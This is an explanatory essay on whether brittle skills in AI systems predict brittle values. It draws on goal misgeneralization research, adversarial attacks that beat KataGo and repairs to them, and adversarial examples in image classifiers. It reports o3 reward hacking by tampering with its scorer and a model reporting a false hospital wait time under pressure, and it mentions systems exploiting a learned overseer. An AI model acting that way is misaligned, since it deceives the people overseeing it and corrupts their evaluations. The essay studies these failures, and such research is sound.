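# Do brittle capabilities predict brittle values in AI systems?

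## What do "robust" skills and "robust" values mean?

A machine-learning system gets its behaviour from training, not from rules written by a programmer. Training runs the system on many examples or practice tasks, scores the results, and adjusts the system's weights (the millions or billions of numbers inside it) to raise the scores. The trained system can be very good at its task, but it was only scored on situations that came up in training, and it may do something nobody intended in other situations. Engineers call a system robust if it keeps working as intended in those other situations or under attack, and brittle if it doesn't.

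Very strong systems can be brittle. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) reports that KataGo, a Go program that normally plays better than any human, lost more than 97% of its games to opponents trained to trick it into blunders. Some people who work on AI safety worry that if training leaves weaknesses in a skill, it may also leave them in a system's learned values, meaning the goals and preferences that show in what the system steers towards and what it refuses. An assistant that behaved honestly in every test might then behave dishonestly in a situation that no test covered.

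"Robust" and "values" each have several meanings, and people discussing whether brittle skills are evidence of brittle values can switch from one meaning to another without anyone noticing.

### Robust against what?

The training distribution is the range of situations a system met in training, together with how often it met each one. The frequencies matter. A delivery robot that practised for a year in one town and met ice on a single morning has technically trained on ice, but how it handled the ice hardly affected its scores for the year.

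Anything outside that range is out of distribution. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes how failures arise there. Two settings of the weights can score equally well in training but act differently elsewhere. Because their scores are equal, the result of training depends on the learner's inductive biases (its built-in tendencies to reach some solutions before others) and on accidents such as the random numbers it started from.

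If every customer in the practice town had the only blue door in the street, "deliver to the address" and "deliver to the blue door" would earn the same score. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the general problem using a true goal and a proxy goal that usually coincides with it. The two goals can be told apart in a share α of training situations and a larger share β of situations in later use. The problem arises when α is close to zero and β is close to one. If α is one in a thousand, a robot that follows blue doors loses marks on about one practice delivery in a thousand, so the scores do little to discourage the habit. The same robot goes wrong on nearly every delivery in a town where doors can be any colour.

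A new town is an ordinary unfamiliar input, since nobody picked it to cause trouble. The natural measure of robustness to such inputs is how often the system fails, on average, across the situations it is likely to encounter.

Adversarial inputs, which a person or search process chooses because they make the system fail, are a harsher test. Average performance then matters little. A robot that misreads one street sign in a million will pass any realistic road test, but it will fail at once against a vandal who knows which sign it is. Security agencies treat such attacks as a practical problem, and NIST, the US standards body, has issued guidelines on identifying and mitigating them. A program that tries thousands of options and keeps whichever one scores best can also find the scorer's mistakes, even if nobody intended it to.

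Further training tests a different kind of robustness, because it changes the system rather than the input. Developers usually train a language model (a program that produces text, such as the one behind ChatGPT) more than once. They first pretrain it on a huge body of text, then post-train it to turn the text predictor into an assistant. Customers may then retrain it for their own purposes. A value that holds up against every strange question could still disappear in the next round of training.

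*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) provides some evidence on how much these later rounds matter. It compared two models built from the same pretrained Llama-3.1 weights. Meta's post-training produced a model that sometimes takes actions it has judged wrong, while the Tulu 3 post-training, from the research institute Ai2, produced one with no detectable gap between judgment and action. In OLMo-3, another Ai2 model, the gap was present after the first stage of post-training and changed little in later stages. So the same pretrained model can end up with different dispositions, though comparing two post-training recipes is not quite the same as testing whether an established value survives further training.

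### Three things called "values"

A system can have a concept of what people want. For example, it can recognise cruelty in a story or explain why a forged receipt is dishonest. Language models plainly have such concepts, in some detail. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, with one probe for each of six moral categories such as care versus harm and fairness versus cheating. The six patterns were distinct but related, with an average similarity of 0.26 on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Probes like these show that the information is present in the model, but not that the model's actions depend on it.

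A disposition is the tendency to act on the concept, including when that means giving something up. This is what most people mean when they call a person honest, and it is the sense closest to "learned values" as defined above.

An evaluator is a learned function that scores plans or outputs. It can sit outside the system, like a reward model, which developers train on human ratings and then use to score an assistant's answers during post-training. It can also be part of the system. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives the example of PlaNet, a program that generates many possible action sequences, predicts where each would lead with one learned model, and scores the predictions with another. Such a program constantly searches for whatever its evaluator scores highly, while a concept or disposition need not be subject to this kind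 of search.

A model can understand what its developers want without being disposed to do it. Ngo and colleagues argue that this is possible because the model does not select its own goals. An optimization algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce training error, with a bias towards simple solutions, and neither pressure specifically favours good goals. Understanding what people want helps with nearly any task, whatever the model's goals, just as a con artist benefits from knowing what his victims consider honest.

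METR, a group that tests AI models, reports a case of this in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's o3 cheated on some programming tasks by tampering with the code that scored it. When the testers asked whether its actions fit the user's intentions, o3 often answered that they did not, though on other tasks it reliably answered that they did.

Reblitz-Richardson measured the gap more systematically, with 248 short scenarios. In one, Dana works in the office of a hospital where the average emergency wait is 38 minutes. A bonus that pays for three jobs, including hers, depends on reporting a wait of less than 30. When asked in the third person what Dana should do, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently chose the honest figure. When placed in Dana's position, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts. Across the scenarios that passed screening, the model took the action it had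 judged wrong about one time in five. It did so less often in matched versions without the pressure.

That figure may partly reflect the difference between a considered answer and a quick one, because the model wrote out its reasoning before giving a judgement but had to act by naming a single letter. When it reasoned about the stakes first, its choices moved back towards its judgements. These are also small models by current standards. Still, a disposition that depends on whether the model stops to reason is weaker than the concept behind it, and the review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the gap between judgement and behaviour widens sharply once models work as autonomous agents.

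### Falling over and going to the wrong house

A system can fail out of distribution because it loses its skill, or because it keeps its skill but pursues the wrong goal. Ngo and colleagues call the first capability misgeneralization, in which the system "acts incompetently out-of-distribution". They call the second goal misgeneralization, in which its behaviour "competently advances a high-level goal, but not the intended one". The delivery robot can illustrate all four combinations of robust or brittle skills and values.

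| | Intended goal | Some other goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Competent** | It carries the parcel to the right house. | It carries the parcel quickly and safely to the wrong house. |
| **Not competent** | It sets off for the right house and falls over at the kerb. | It sets off for the wrong house and falls over at the kerb. |

Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, treats the robustness of a system's skills and the robustness of its objective as two separate quantities. If a delivery robot falls over on the way, the fall doesn't show whether it was heading for the right house. An engineer who repairs its balance may get a correct delivery or an efficient delivery to the wrong house. More robust skills are therefore not always welcome, because for some systems, confusion in a new situation would be better than skilled pursuit of the wrong objective. Ngo and colleagues make the same point about planners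 like PlaNet. A better model of the world reduces blunders, but if the part that scores outcomes has a systematic bias, better prediction leads the system more reliably to the wrong outcome.

Failures of skill and failures of values also differ in how much harm they can cause. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) argue in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an incompetent agent risks only accidents, while an agent with a wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes.

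These definitions don't depend on whether machines have desires. For Shah and colleagues, a system is capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or a short round of retraining, gets it to do the task well. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if an observer can view that behaviour as doing the corresponding task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system that could achieve the intended goal in a new setting instead behaves consistently with some other goal. They showed both a capability failure and goal misgeneralization in a single trained agent. The agent got stuck when they flipped its view upside down, which was a capability failure. It misgeneralized its goal when it skilfully followed a guide that led it astray.

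Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization statistically, by comparing two probabilities for the path τ that a system follows in the new setting. The first, p_agt(τ), is the probability that an agent pursuing some reward would follow that path, averaged over the possible rewards. The second, p_dev(τ), is the corresponding probability for a device that follows fixed rules and has no aim. The system is misgeneralizing its goal if it earns little of the intended reward and p_agt(τ) is larger than p_dev(τ) on average. This definition easily covers a robot that keeps arriving at blue doors but excludes one that spins in circles.

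Skills and values are sometimes hard to tell apart. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that judging whether a target is worth pursuing includes judging whether the system can reach it, which is itself a skill. Langosco and colleagues concede that failures of skill and failures of values are hard to separate in systems that learn from labelled examples, where knowing how the world works is not clearly distinct from knowing what to aim for.

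An AI system can also learn a wrong goal from correct instructions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) separates goal misspecification, where the training objective fails to capture what people want, from goal misgeneralization, which can happen even under a perfect objective. If the office rewarded the robot for reaching blue doors, the goal was misspecified. If the office rewarded correct deliveries and the robot learned to seek blue doors anyway, the goal was misgeneralized. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that a version of misgeneralization is possible. When two goals call for the same best behaviour in every training situation but sharply different behaviour elsewhere, training may produce a robustly capable agent that goes wrong outside those situations. The proof doesn't show how likely this is, which has to be tested by experiment.

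### The inference

With these terms in place, the argument from brittle skills to brittle values goes as follows.

1. Highly capable systems contain brittle representations, meaning internal encodings of concepts that break on some inputs.
2. Training produces values by the same process as skills, or builds them from the same representations.
3. So the values of these systems will be brittle too.
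4. Brittle values are dangerous.

Conclusion: highly capable systems will be dangerous in some situations, even if they behave well throughout training.

Premise 2 supports pessimism only in combination with premise 1. Ngo and colleagues expect goals to draw on the same representations as everything else, and infer that where those representations are robust, the goals will also generalize coherently. Their example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, which learned to follow instructions in English and then followed them in French. The best-known evidence for premise 1 concerns adversarial inputs, and may be a poor guide to how models handle ordinary unfamiliar ones. A second gap lies between premises 2 and 3. Representations are concepts, while the values that matter for safety are mostly dispositions, and a model with sound concepts can still have bad dispositions.

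*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defends premise 4. It argues that a superintelligent machine would have to care about people "in precisely the right way" for them to get anything.

Each step has critics. Against premise 1, KataGo's author David Wu, in the discussion under the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, attributes the Go flaw to positions that were rare in training and to the program's particular network design. On premise 2, Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* suggests that growing intelligence corrects mistakes about the world but may not correct mistakes about what people want. One objection to the move to premise 3 is that skills and goals vary separately in experiments, so the state of one is a poor guide to the state of the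 other. Against premise 4, some researchers hold that only an evaluator under heavy search has to be nearly flawless, while a disposition that guides the search can be imperfect and still safe.

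## How can an amateur beat a Go program that is stronger than any human?

The best evidence for premise 1, that highly capable systems contain brittle representations, comes from KataGo, a Go program that David Wu first released in 2019. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, won 14 of 15 games without computer help during play against a KataGo program that was then the strongest on a popular Go server. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* puts him at about the level of an international master in chess, but players that good normally have no chance against KataGo. He won by copying a trick from another AI system that he, Wang and their colleagues had trained to beat KataGo.

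### The rules that matter

Black and White take turns placing stones on the crossing points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that sit next to each other along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group removes the whole group from the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

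Groups often end up in a race. When a black group and a white group trap each other, each side fills the other's liberties, and the group that runs out first is captured. Good players therefore count liberties constantly. A player who overcounts will leave a group undefended when it needs help, and lose it.

### Training an opponent to find the flaw

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a board position and outputs promising moves and an estimated chance of winning. The search plays out possible continuations and uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional with no search. Beyond about 128 visits per move, it is better than any human.

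KataGo learned by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, by much the same method, but always against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary had no access to KataGo's weights, but it could query KataGo's network on any position, and its search used the answers to predict KataGo's replies. Training began against an early, weak version of KataGo because a new player learns little from losing every game. Whenever the adversary started winning, Wang and colleagues gave it a harder opponent, first moving through stronger versions of KataGo and then increasing the amount of search KataGo used.

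The first weakness the researchers found was a technicality of scoring. The adversary secured one corner, scattered a few stones in KataGo's territory and passed. KataGo passed too, which ended the game, and the computer scoring rules gave it no credit for territory with stray enemy stones in it. Some Go players did not accept this as a real flaw, because human players would have agreed that the stray stones were dead and given KataGo the win. The researchers added a hand-written rule to stop KataGo from passing too early, then trained a new adversary against the patched program. The new adversary exploited a more serious weakness.

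### The cyclic attack

The new adversary starts a small group inside an area that KataGo controls. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that link up into a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties. For most of this time KataGo could save the ring with an ordinary move, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late.

Pelrine analyzed one such game on the project's *Game analysis* page. By move 9, KataGo estimated its chances of winning at above 90%. At move 20 the adversary began a square of four stones that any player would consider dead, and from move 74 it used them in an encirclement that took more than a hundred moves. KataGo could have saved its ring until move 189. Pelrine thought someone who had played for only a few months might have saved it. In another game, KataGo's estimate of its chances was 91% at move 248, under 1% at move 250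 and over 99% at move 254. The estimate swung three more times before the adversary captured the ring at move 273.

The adversary is otherwise terrible at Go. A novice among the researchers beat it, and in more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked at about novice level. Beginners can therefore beat a program that beats KataGo, even though KataGo beats professionals. This makes the result much more significant, because a program that beat KataGo by being better at Go would only show that KataGo had room to improve.

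### How often it works

The final version of the paper by Wang and colleagues gives these results for the adversary, which used 600 visits per move throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 4,096, with the rule against early passing | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

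Training this adversary took at most 14.0% of the computing power that went into KataGo, since the figure for KataGo is a minimum. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, a post by the same team (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, July 2023), instead leads with 94 wins in 100 games for 8% of the computing power. Those figures match an earlier snapshot of the same adversary, which the final paper lists as using 7.6% of the computing power and winning 94% of games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits.

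One commenter on the forum post objected that even 7% to 14% of KataGo's training is a significant amount, so it's misleading to just say that humans can beat KataGo. That is fair as a description of how hard the flaw was to find, but the flaw was much easier to exploit afterwards. Pelrine learned the attack from game records and won with it even after giving the server's program nine free moves at the start. With that handicap, a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

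More search helps KataGo, but only up to a point. Pelrine took ten positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits, each the last point at which it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But KataGo also lost games at a million visits to an adversary trained against deeper search, and in five positions from those games it still chose a losing move after a billion visits. Even 10 million visits takes over an hour per move on a good home computer, so no practical amount of search removes the problem.

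Other Go programs also have the flaw. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, even though its search was still predicting KataGo's moves. Tony Wang pointed out in the forum discussion that a person who won 3.5% of games against the world's top player would rank in about the top 250. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero by hand at 100,000 visits, and other players have used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Sai and Tencent's FineArt.

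### Why rings?

Wu gave his explanation in the comments under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer could pass information about a point only to neighbouring points. Information from the far end of a group had to travel step by step through dozens of layers, which Wu compares to a game of telephone.

Under that restriction, an easy way to count liberties is to pass running totals from stone to stone. If a total of 3 arrives at a stone from the east, and the stone has one empty point directly to its north, the total passed on to the west is 4. This works for any group shaped like a tree, meaning a line of stones that may branch but never closes on itself. There is only one path between any two stones in such a group, so each liberty is counted only once.

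On a ring, the running total of liberties can come back to where it started and go round again. If the ring has 8 liberties, the total is correct after one lap, but nothing marks those liberties as already counted, so a second lap makes it 16. Suppose the enemy group outside has 10 liberties. The ring is losing the race by 8 to 10 and needs help at once, but with a count of 16 it appears to be winning easily, so KataGo plays elsewhere.

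The correct method has to keep track of which points it has already counted. Programmers make the same mistake when they write code to explore a network of connections and forget to mark the places it has visited, so that the code works on trees but fails on loops. KataGo's inputs help somewhat, but according to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), the paper that introduced KataGo, they directly show only whether a group has one, two or three liberties. The network has to work out any larger number itself. This could explain why KataGo's estimates collapse so late, since it is given the exact count only when the ring is nearly dead, but nobody has shown that it does.

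Training also did little to push the network toward the better method. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt come up naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, a notable case appears only every few years. Small rings, such as the stones around a single empty point, are common and cause no trouble. The flaw therefore has almost no effect on KataGo's average performance. Wu had known about it for some time. Writing as lightvector in the Go forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, he dates its discovery to around 2020 or 2021. It became a serious problem only once an opponent could produce rings on purpose.

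Wu said he was more than 70% confident in the general explanation, that a convolutional network had seen too few examples of rings, though the details of the double counting could be wrong. The forum post's author doubted that this was the whole story, because KataGo handles other problems in which a group has liberties inside it. Wu replied that this supports his explanation, because KataGo succeeds on those problems when there is no large ring and fails when there is one. When he edited a position to break the ring but left the rest of the fight unchanged, the misjudgement usually went away.

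Wang and colleagues looked for the same effect inside the network by building pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two. One position in each pair contained a complete ring and the other a broken one, while the best move and the safety of every group stayed the same. The network's internal activity diverged sharply in a few channels of its 26th layer, and later training on ring positions changed the activity in those same channels. This is good evidence that the ring itself triggers the error, but it doesn't show what the network is adding up. Haoxing Du, who had studied Leela Zero's network, wrote in the forum discussion that one research group had looked into a problem related to liberty counting and had made little progress. No study since then seems to have tested the double-counting idea directly.

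If Wu is right, KataGo learned a concept that differs from "liberties" but matches it in nearly every game people play. Some commenters took this as evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that many different learners converge on the same concepts because of how the world is structured.

### Three attempts at a repair

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested three ways to repair the flaw by training new adversaries against each. The flaw should be fixable because it is known and simple to describe, especially in a game where the program is so strong and its opponent can only place stones or pass.

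Wu had already started on one of them. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's practice games began from ring positions he had picked by hand, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against KataGo playing with search. But after more training, the adversary won 47% at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings. Tseng and colleagues then beat two KataGo networks, from December 2023 and May 2024, that had had at least twice as much of this practice.

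For the next repair, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final network beat every adversary from the earlier rounds but did not beat new ones.

The third repair replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, a design that can pass information directly between distant points on the board. The researchers trained one from scratch until, with 32,768 visits, it played at about the level of the best humans.

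| Repair | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-picked positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, continued from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
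| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the same separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary in the table took less than 5% as much computing power to train as the network it attacked, but it was nearly useless once that network searched more deeply. Wang and colleagues guessed that an adversary would need about 10,000 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor) to win 90% of games against the May 2023 network. The original adversary had reached 94% after about 1,200. Defending against any one known attack takes little computing power, so training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely. In the nine-round experiment, though, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them.

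Oddly, a network can train on many rings without learning to handle rings in general. In the discussion under *Beyond the Board*, a summary of these experiments, Wu explains that "ring" covers an enormous number of different fights, which vary in the size of the ring, whether the group inside it is alive or dead, and whether the ring is racing an outside group. KataGo learns the ordinary versions of these fights from millions of practice games, but too little of that knowledge carries over to rings. Each new adversary probably finds one or two of the remaining gaps and then stops searching. A human who has understood the trick once can handle the variations, which Tseng and colleagues say hardly matter to people.

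The transformer result counts against part of Wu's account. If the flaw came from passing totals between neighbouring points, a network that can connect distant points directly should have been less vulnerable, yet even the original adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. Wu had said in advance that he didn't know how a transformer would do. A transformer could still learn a shortcut that fails on rings, and Tseng and colleagues allow that a much deeper one might avoid the problem. They now suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself is unlikely to explore positions that neither copy would create.

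The other half of Wu's account, the shortage of examples, looks stronger because it also seems to explain the "gift" attack, which involves no ring. This attack relies on superko, a rule that forbids moves that recreate an earlier position of the whole board. The adversary sets up a shape in which KataGo gives away two stones and superko then forbids it from recapturing. Wu found that changing the superko rule did not change the network's predictions in these positions. The choice of rule almost never affects the right move, so the network had hardly any examples of the exception to learn from.

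### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and nobody seems to have published win rates for a newly trained adversary against any later network. KataGo has changed a good deal since then. Its developers were still training it in May 2026, when the release notes *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) announced experimental support for training transformers. A transformer network was out by August, and AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, wrote in *Transformers are here* that it misreads complicated fights less often. That may include fights over rings, but the announcement doesn't mention them.

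Every network that these researchers trained a new attack against, including their own transformer, lost a large share of its games at some level of search. The current networks are probably not immune either. According to an April 2025 entry on KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, neural networks for Go are generally weaker in positions with very large groups or capturing races, and a cyclic attack usually involves both.

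### Was this a failure of goals?

KataGo was trying to win in all of these games. Training had fitted one output of its network to predict who would win, and the search favoured moves for which that output gave KataGo a high chance of winning. For most of a typical lost game, the network wrongly predicted a KataGo win with over 99% confidence, and KataGo made moves that would have been reasonable for a player that far ahead. If it had instead learned to value building rings, its estimate would have fallen as the ring came under threat, and it would have kept building anyway. KataGo's losses were failures of capability, like the delivery robot falling at the kerb on its way to the right house.

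The passing trick is a less clear case. KataGo passes when a human would consider the game won. Wang and colleagues rejected the explanation that it had learned the human standard for winning instead of the computer's, because they had switched off its options for human-style play. In the games they checked, the network predicted after its last move that it would win, with more than 99.5% confidence and by an average of 134.5 points, but it won 1.2% of the time. That looks like a bad prediction of the score, but a program that had learned a slightly wrong definition of territory would behave in much the same way.

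KataGo evaluates positions by predicting who will win, and the adversary found positions that it badly overrates. Gleave and colleagues warn that an AI system in training could exploit a learned overseer in the same way. But KataGo's error was factual. It misjudged whether some stones would survive, and the rest of the game showed whether they did. KataGo also didn't have to learn from examples what its developers wanted, because the rules of Go define a win and the training software applied those rules to every game. An assistant that learns honesty from human ratings has no comparable set of rules, so the Go results alone can't show whether its honesty would have similar gaps.

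## Why would a flaw found in Go playing also appear in learned values?

KataGo's training left a gap in its concept of a liberty, even though the concept is simple and every game was scored correctly. Honesty is much harder to define, and the people who rate an AI assistant's answers make mistakes. KataGo and the assistant both learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each weight to reduce the error. If gradient descent left a gap in KataGo's concept of a liberty, it should also leave gaps in an assistant's concept of honesty, and probably larger ones.

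This is the best short argument for premises 2 and 3, that values come from the same process as skills and so will also be brittle. The argument depends on whether the Go flaw reflects something general about learned concepts.

### Did KataGo learn the wrong concept?

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* says its author had been certain that strong Go programs would learn liberties robustly, and counts KataGo's failure to do so as evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis. A commenter made the objection more precise. On one version of the hypothesis, a learner that gets close to a natural concept should end up learning it, as water near a valley floor runs down to it. The learner should not settle stably on a near copy of the concept, but KataGo seemed to have done this with "liberty".

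Wu replied that training could have settled on either of two concepts. One is the number of different empty points that touch the group. The other is a running total that double-counts on rings, which Wu considers less elegant but easier to compute. The data contained so few of the large rings that distinguish the two concepts that a small difference in how easy each was to learn was enough to determine which one the network learned.

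Wu's reply is compatible with a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which learners converge on simple concepts but which concepts are simple depends on the learner. Wu found the same misjudgement in three other Go programs, so separately trained programs did converge, but on a concept that people don't use. All of them were convolutional networks trained by self-play, so this is weak evidence about other kinds of learner. It still suggests that a developer who uses a second model of the same design to check the first may miss mistakes that both models share.

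Another commenter thought KataGo had almost learned the natural concept, and that methods for making networks robust would correct the remaining error. The post had left open whether KataGo had one or two bugs or "a huge field of miscalibrations". Each repair that Tseng and colleagues tested lost to a new adversary, which fits the second description better.

### The 2018 exchange about squiggles

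Eliezer Yudkowsky (co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*) and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed about this in 2018. In *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Zack Davis (2024) quotes their exchange at length and checks it against later experiments.

Yudkowsky accepted that gradient descent could produce human-level thinking, but he expected the learned function to have "weird squiggles", meaning special inputs that look like typical training data but make the system depart from what its designers intended. He did not think that, by the time people were trying to build human-level AI, anyone would have a competitive training method that left no squiggles for a powerful intelligence to find. He thought no amount of computing power the universe could supply would remove them.

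Christiano guessed that classifying every slightly altered image correctly takes a bigger network and more data than classifying most of them. He thought that with enough of both, adversarial training (attacking the network during training and teaching it the right answer for each attack) would probably work. He asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

Yudkowsky's prediction was about what people would achieve by a certain time against a very capable attacker, while Christiano's was about what would happen with sufficient resources, for small changes to ordinary images. Both could be right if the resources needed turn out to be more than anyone can provide. Image classifiers are the best place to check, because researchers have been attacking and repairing them for more than a decade.

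### Why do tiny changes fool image classifiers?

During training, gradient descent calculates how to change each weight to reduce the error on an image. An attacker can run the same calculation on the pixels and shift each one slightly in the direction that increases the error. A photo of a dog altered this way still looks like a dog to any person, but the classifier may be almost certain that it's a truck.

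Separately trained classifiers often make the same mistake on the same altered image. If their mistakes came from random gaps left by hasty learning, different classifiers wouldn't make the same ones so often.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offer a better explanation. Suppose there are two classes, and let y be +1 for one and −1 for the other. A feature f is any rule that turns an image x into a number. It is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the class:

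E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robustly useful if this stays true when an attacker picks the worst small change δ for every image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

Ordinary training favours any feature that helps a model get the right answer, whether or not an attacker could easily alter that feature. Pointed ears help to identify cats and are hard to remove without anyone noticing. A faint texture in the pixels might identify cats just as well, but an attacker can reverse it without visibly changing the image.

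To show that such faint patterns carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks completely mislabelled. They altered each photo slightly so that an ordinary classifier put it in the wrong class, then labelled it as that class. For example, a dog with an invisible "cat" pattern was labelled a cat. They trained new networks on these photos and tested them on normal, correctly labelled photos. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, the new networks got 63.3% right when the wrong labels were random. In a harder version, each class always received the same wrong label, so a network that relied on features people can see would get normal photos wrong. The networks still got 43.7% right, compared with 10% for random guessing.

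This also explains why classifiers share mistakes, since networks trained on similar photos learn similar patterns. It doesn't explain every attack, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for attacks that exploit a blind spot in a particular set of weights.

The other account concerns geometry. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) gave networks a much simpler task, which was to classify points in 500 dimensions as lying on a sphere of radius 1 or a sphere of radius 1.3. One network made no errors on 20 million random points. A deliberate search still found misclassified points on the spheres, at an average distance of only 0.18 from a random starting point. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere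 were 1.25 apart.

A second, simpler network shows how this can happen. It rotates the 500 coordinates, computes a weighted sum of their squares, and compares the sum with 1. It classifies every point correctly only if all 500 weights lie between about 0.59 (1/1.3²) and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the weights were outside that range, yet the estimated error rate was about 1 in 10²⁰. This is because the errors in the weights cancel out on a random point, whereas an attacker picks a point where they add up.

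Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that holds for any classifier on this task. If it gets a share p of the inner sphere right, in n dimensions, the average distance from a point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. With n = 500 and 1% errors, that gives 0.10. With one error in a million, it gives 0.21. Making the classifier ten thousand times more accurate only doubles its safety margin.

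Two of their other results support opposite sides of the 2018 exchange. When the simpler network trained on 50 million points instead of one million, it learned all 500 weights correctly and the errors disappeared, as Christiano would expect. But when the researchers started it at a perfect solution and kept training, it drifted away, and its average score improved while its worst case got much worse. If values behave the same way, a system that started with exactly the right ones could lose them while its test scores rose.

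Real photos are not spread evenly over a sphere, and the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that geometry probably doesn't explain practical attacks on its own. Wu's explanation of the Go flaw is closer to that of Ilyas and colleagues. A running total of liberties is an excellent predictor in nearly every game, several programs share it, and an opponent can exploit it.

### Does more training remove the squiggles?

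The result that most impressed Davis comes from Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They altered photos to make adversarially trained image classifiers misclassify them, then showed each photo to people for a fifth of a second. People chose one of nine categories, such as dog, bird or crab. The changes were small, at most 30 on a scale where two unrelated photos typically differ by about 130. About 90% of answers no longer matched the original photo. When the changes were aimed at a particular category, people chose that category 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Changes of the same size designed to mislead ordinary classifiers barely affected people's answers.

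So people partly share the weaknesses that these classifiers still had after adversarial training. A change still had to be about twice as large to affect people as to affect the classifiers, and Gaziv and colleagues describe the gap as largely but not completely closed. Davis took this as a sign that the squiggles could be removed after all.

Making image classifiers as robust as people may take an enormous amount of computation. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) measured how robustness on CIFAR-10 grows with network size and data. The best network classified 74% of attacked images correctly, while good classifiers get nearly 100% of normal images right. The paper projected that performance would level off near 90%. People also score about 90%, because some attacks change what the picture shows. Reaching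 that level with 2024 methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips then available. This supports Christiano's view of what is possible but Yudkowsky's view of what is practical, though a better training method could change the estimate.

Scale alone gives less protection. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image models against attacks that people can see but easily ignore, such as coloured shapes laid over a photo. Ten times more training data was associated with a drop of about 3 percentage points in the attacks' success rate, and a model ten times larger with a drop of about 13. Retraining a network on one set of overlaid shapes protected it against new arrangements of shapes, but not against new colours.

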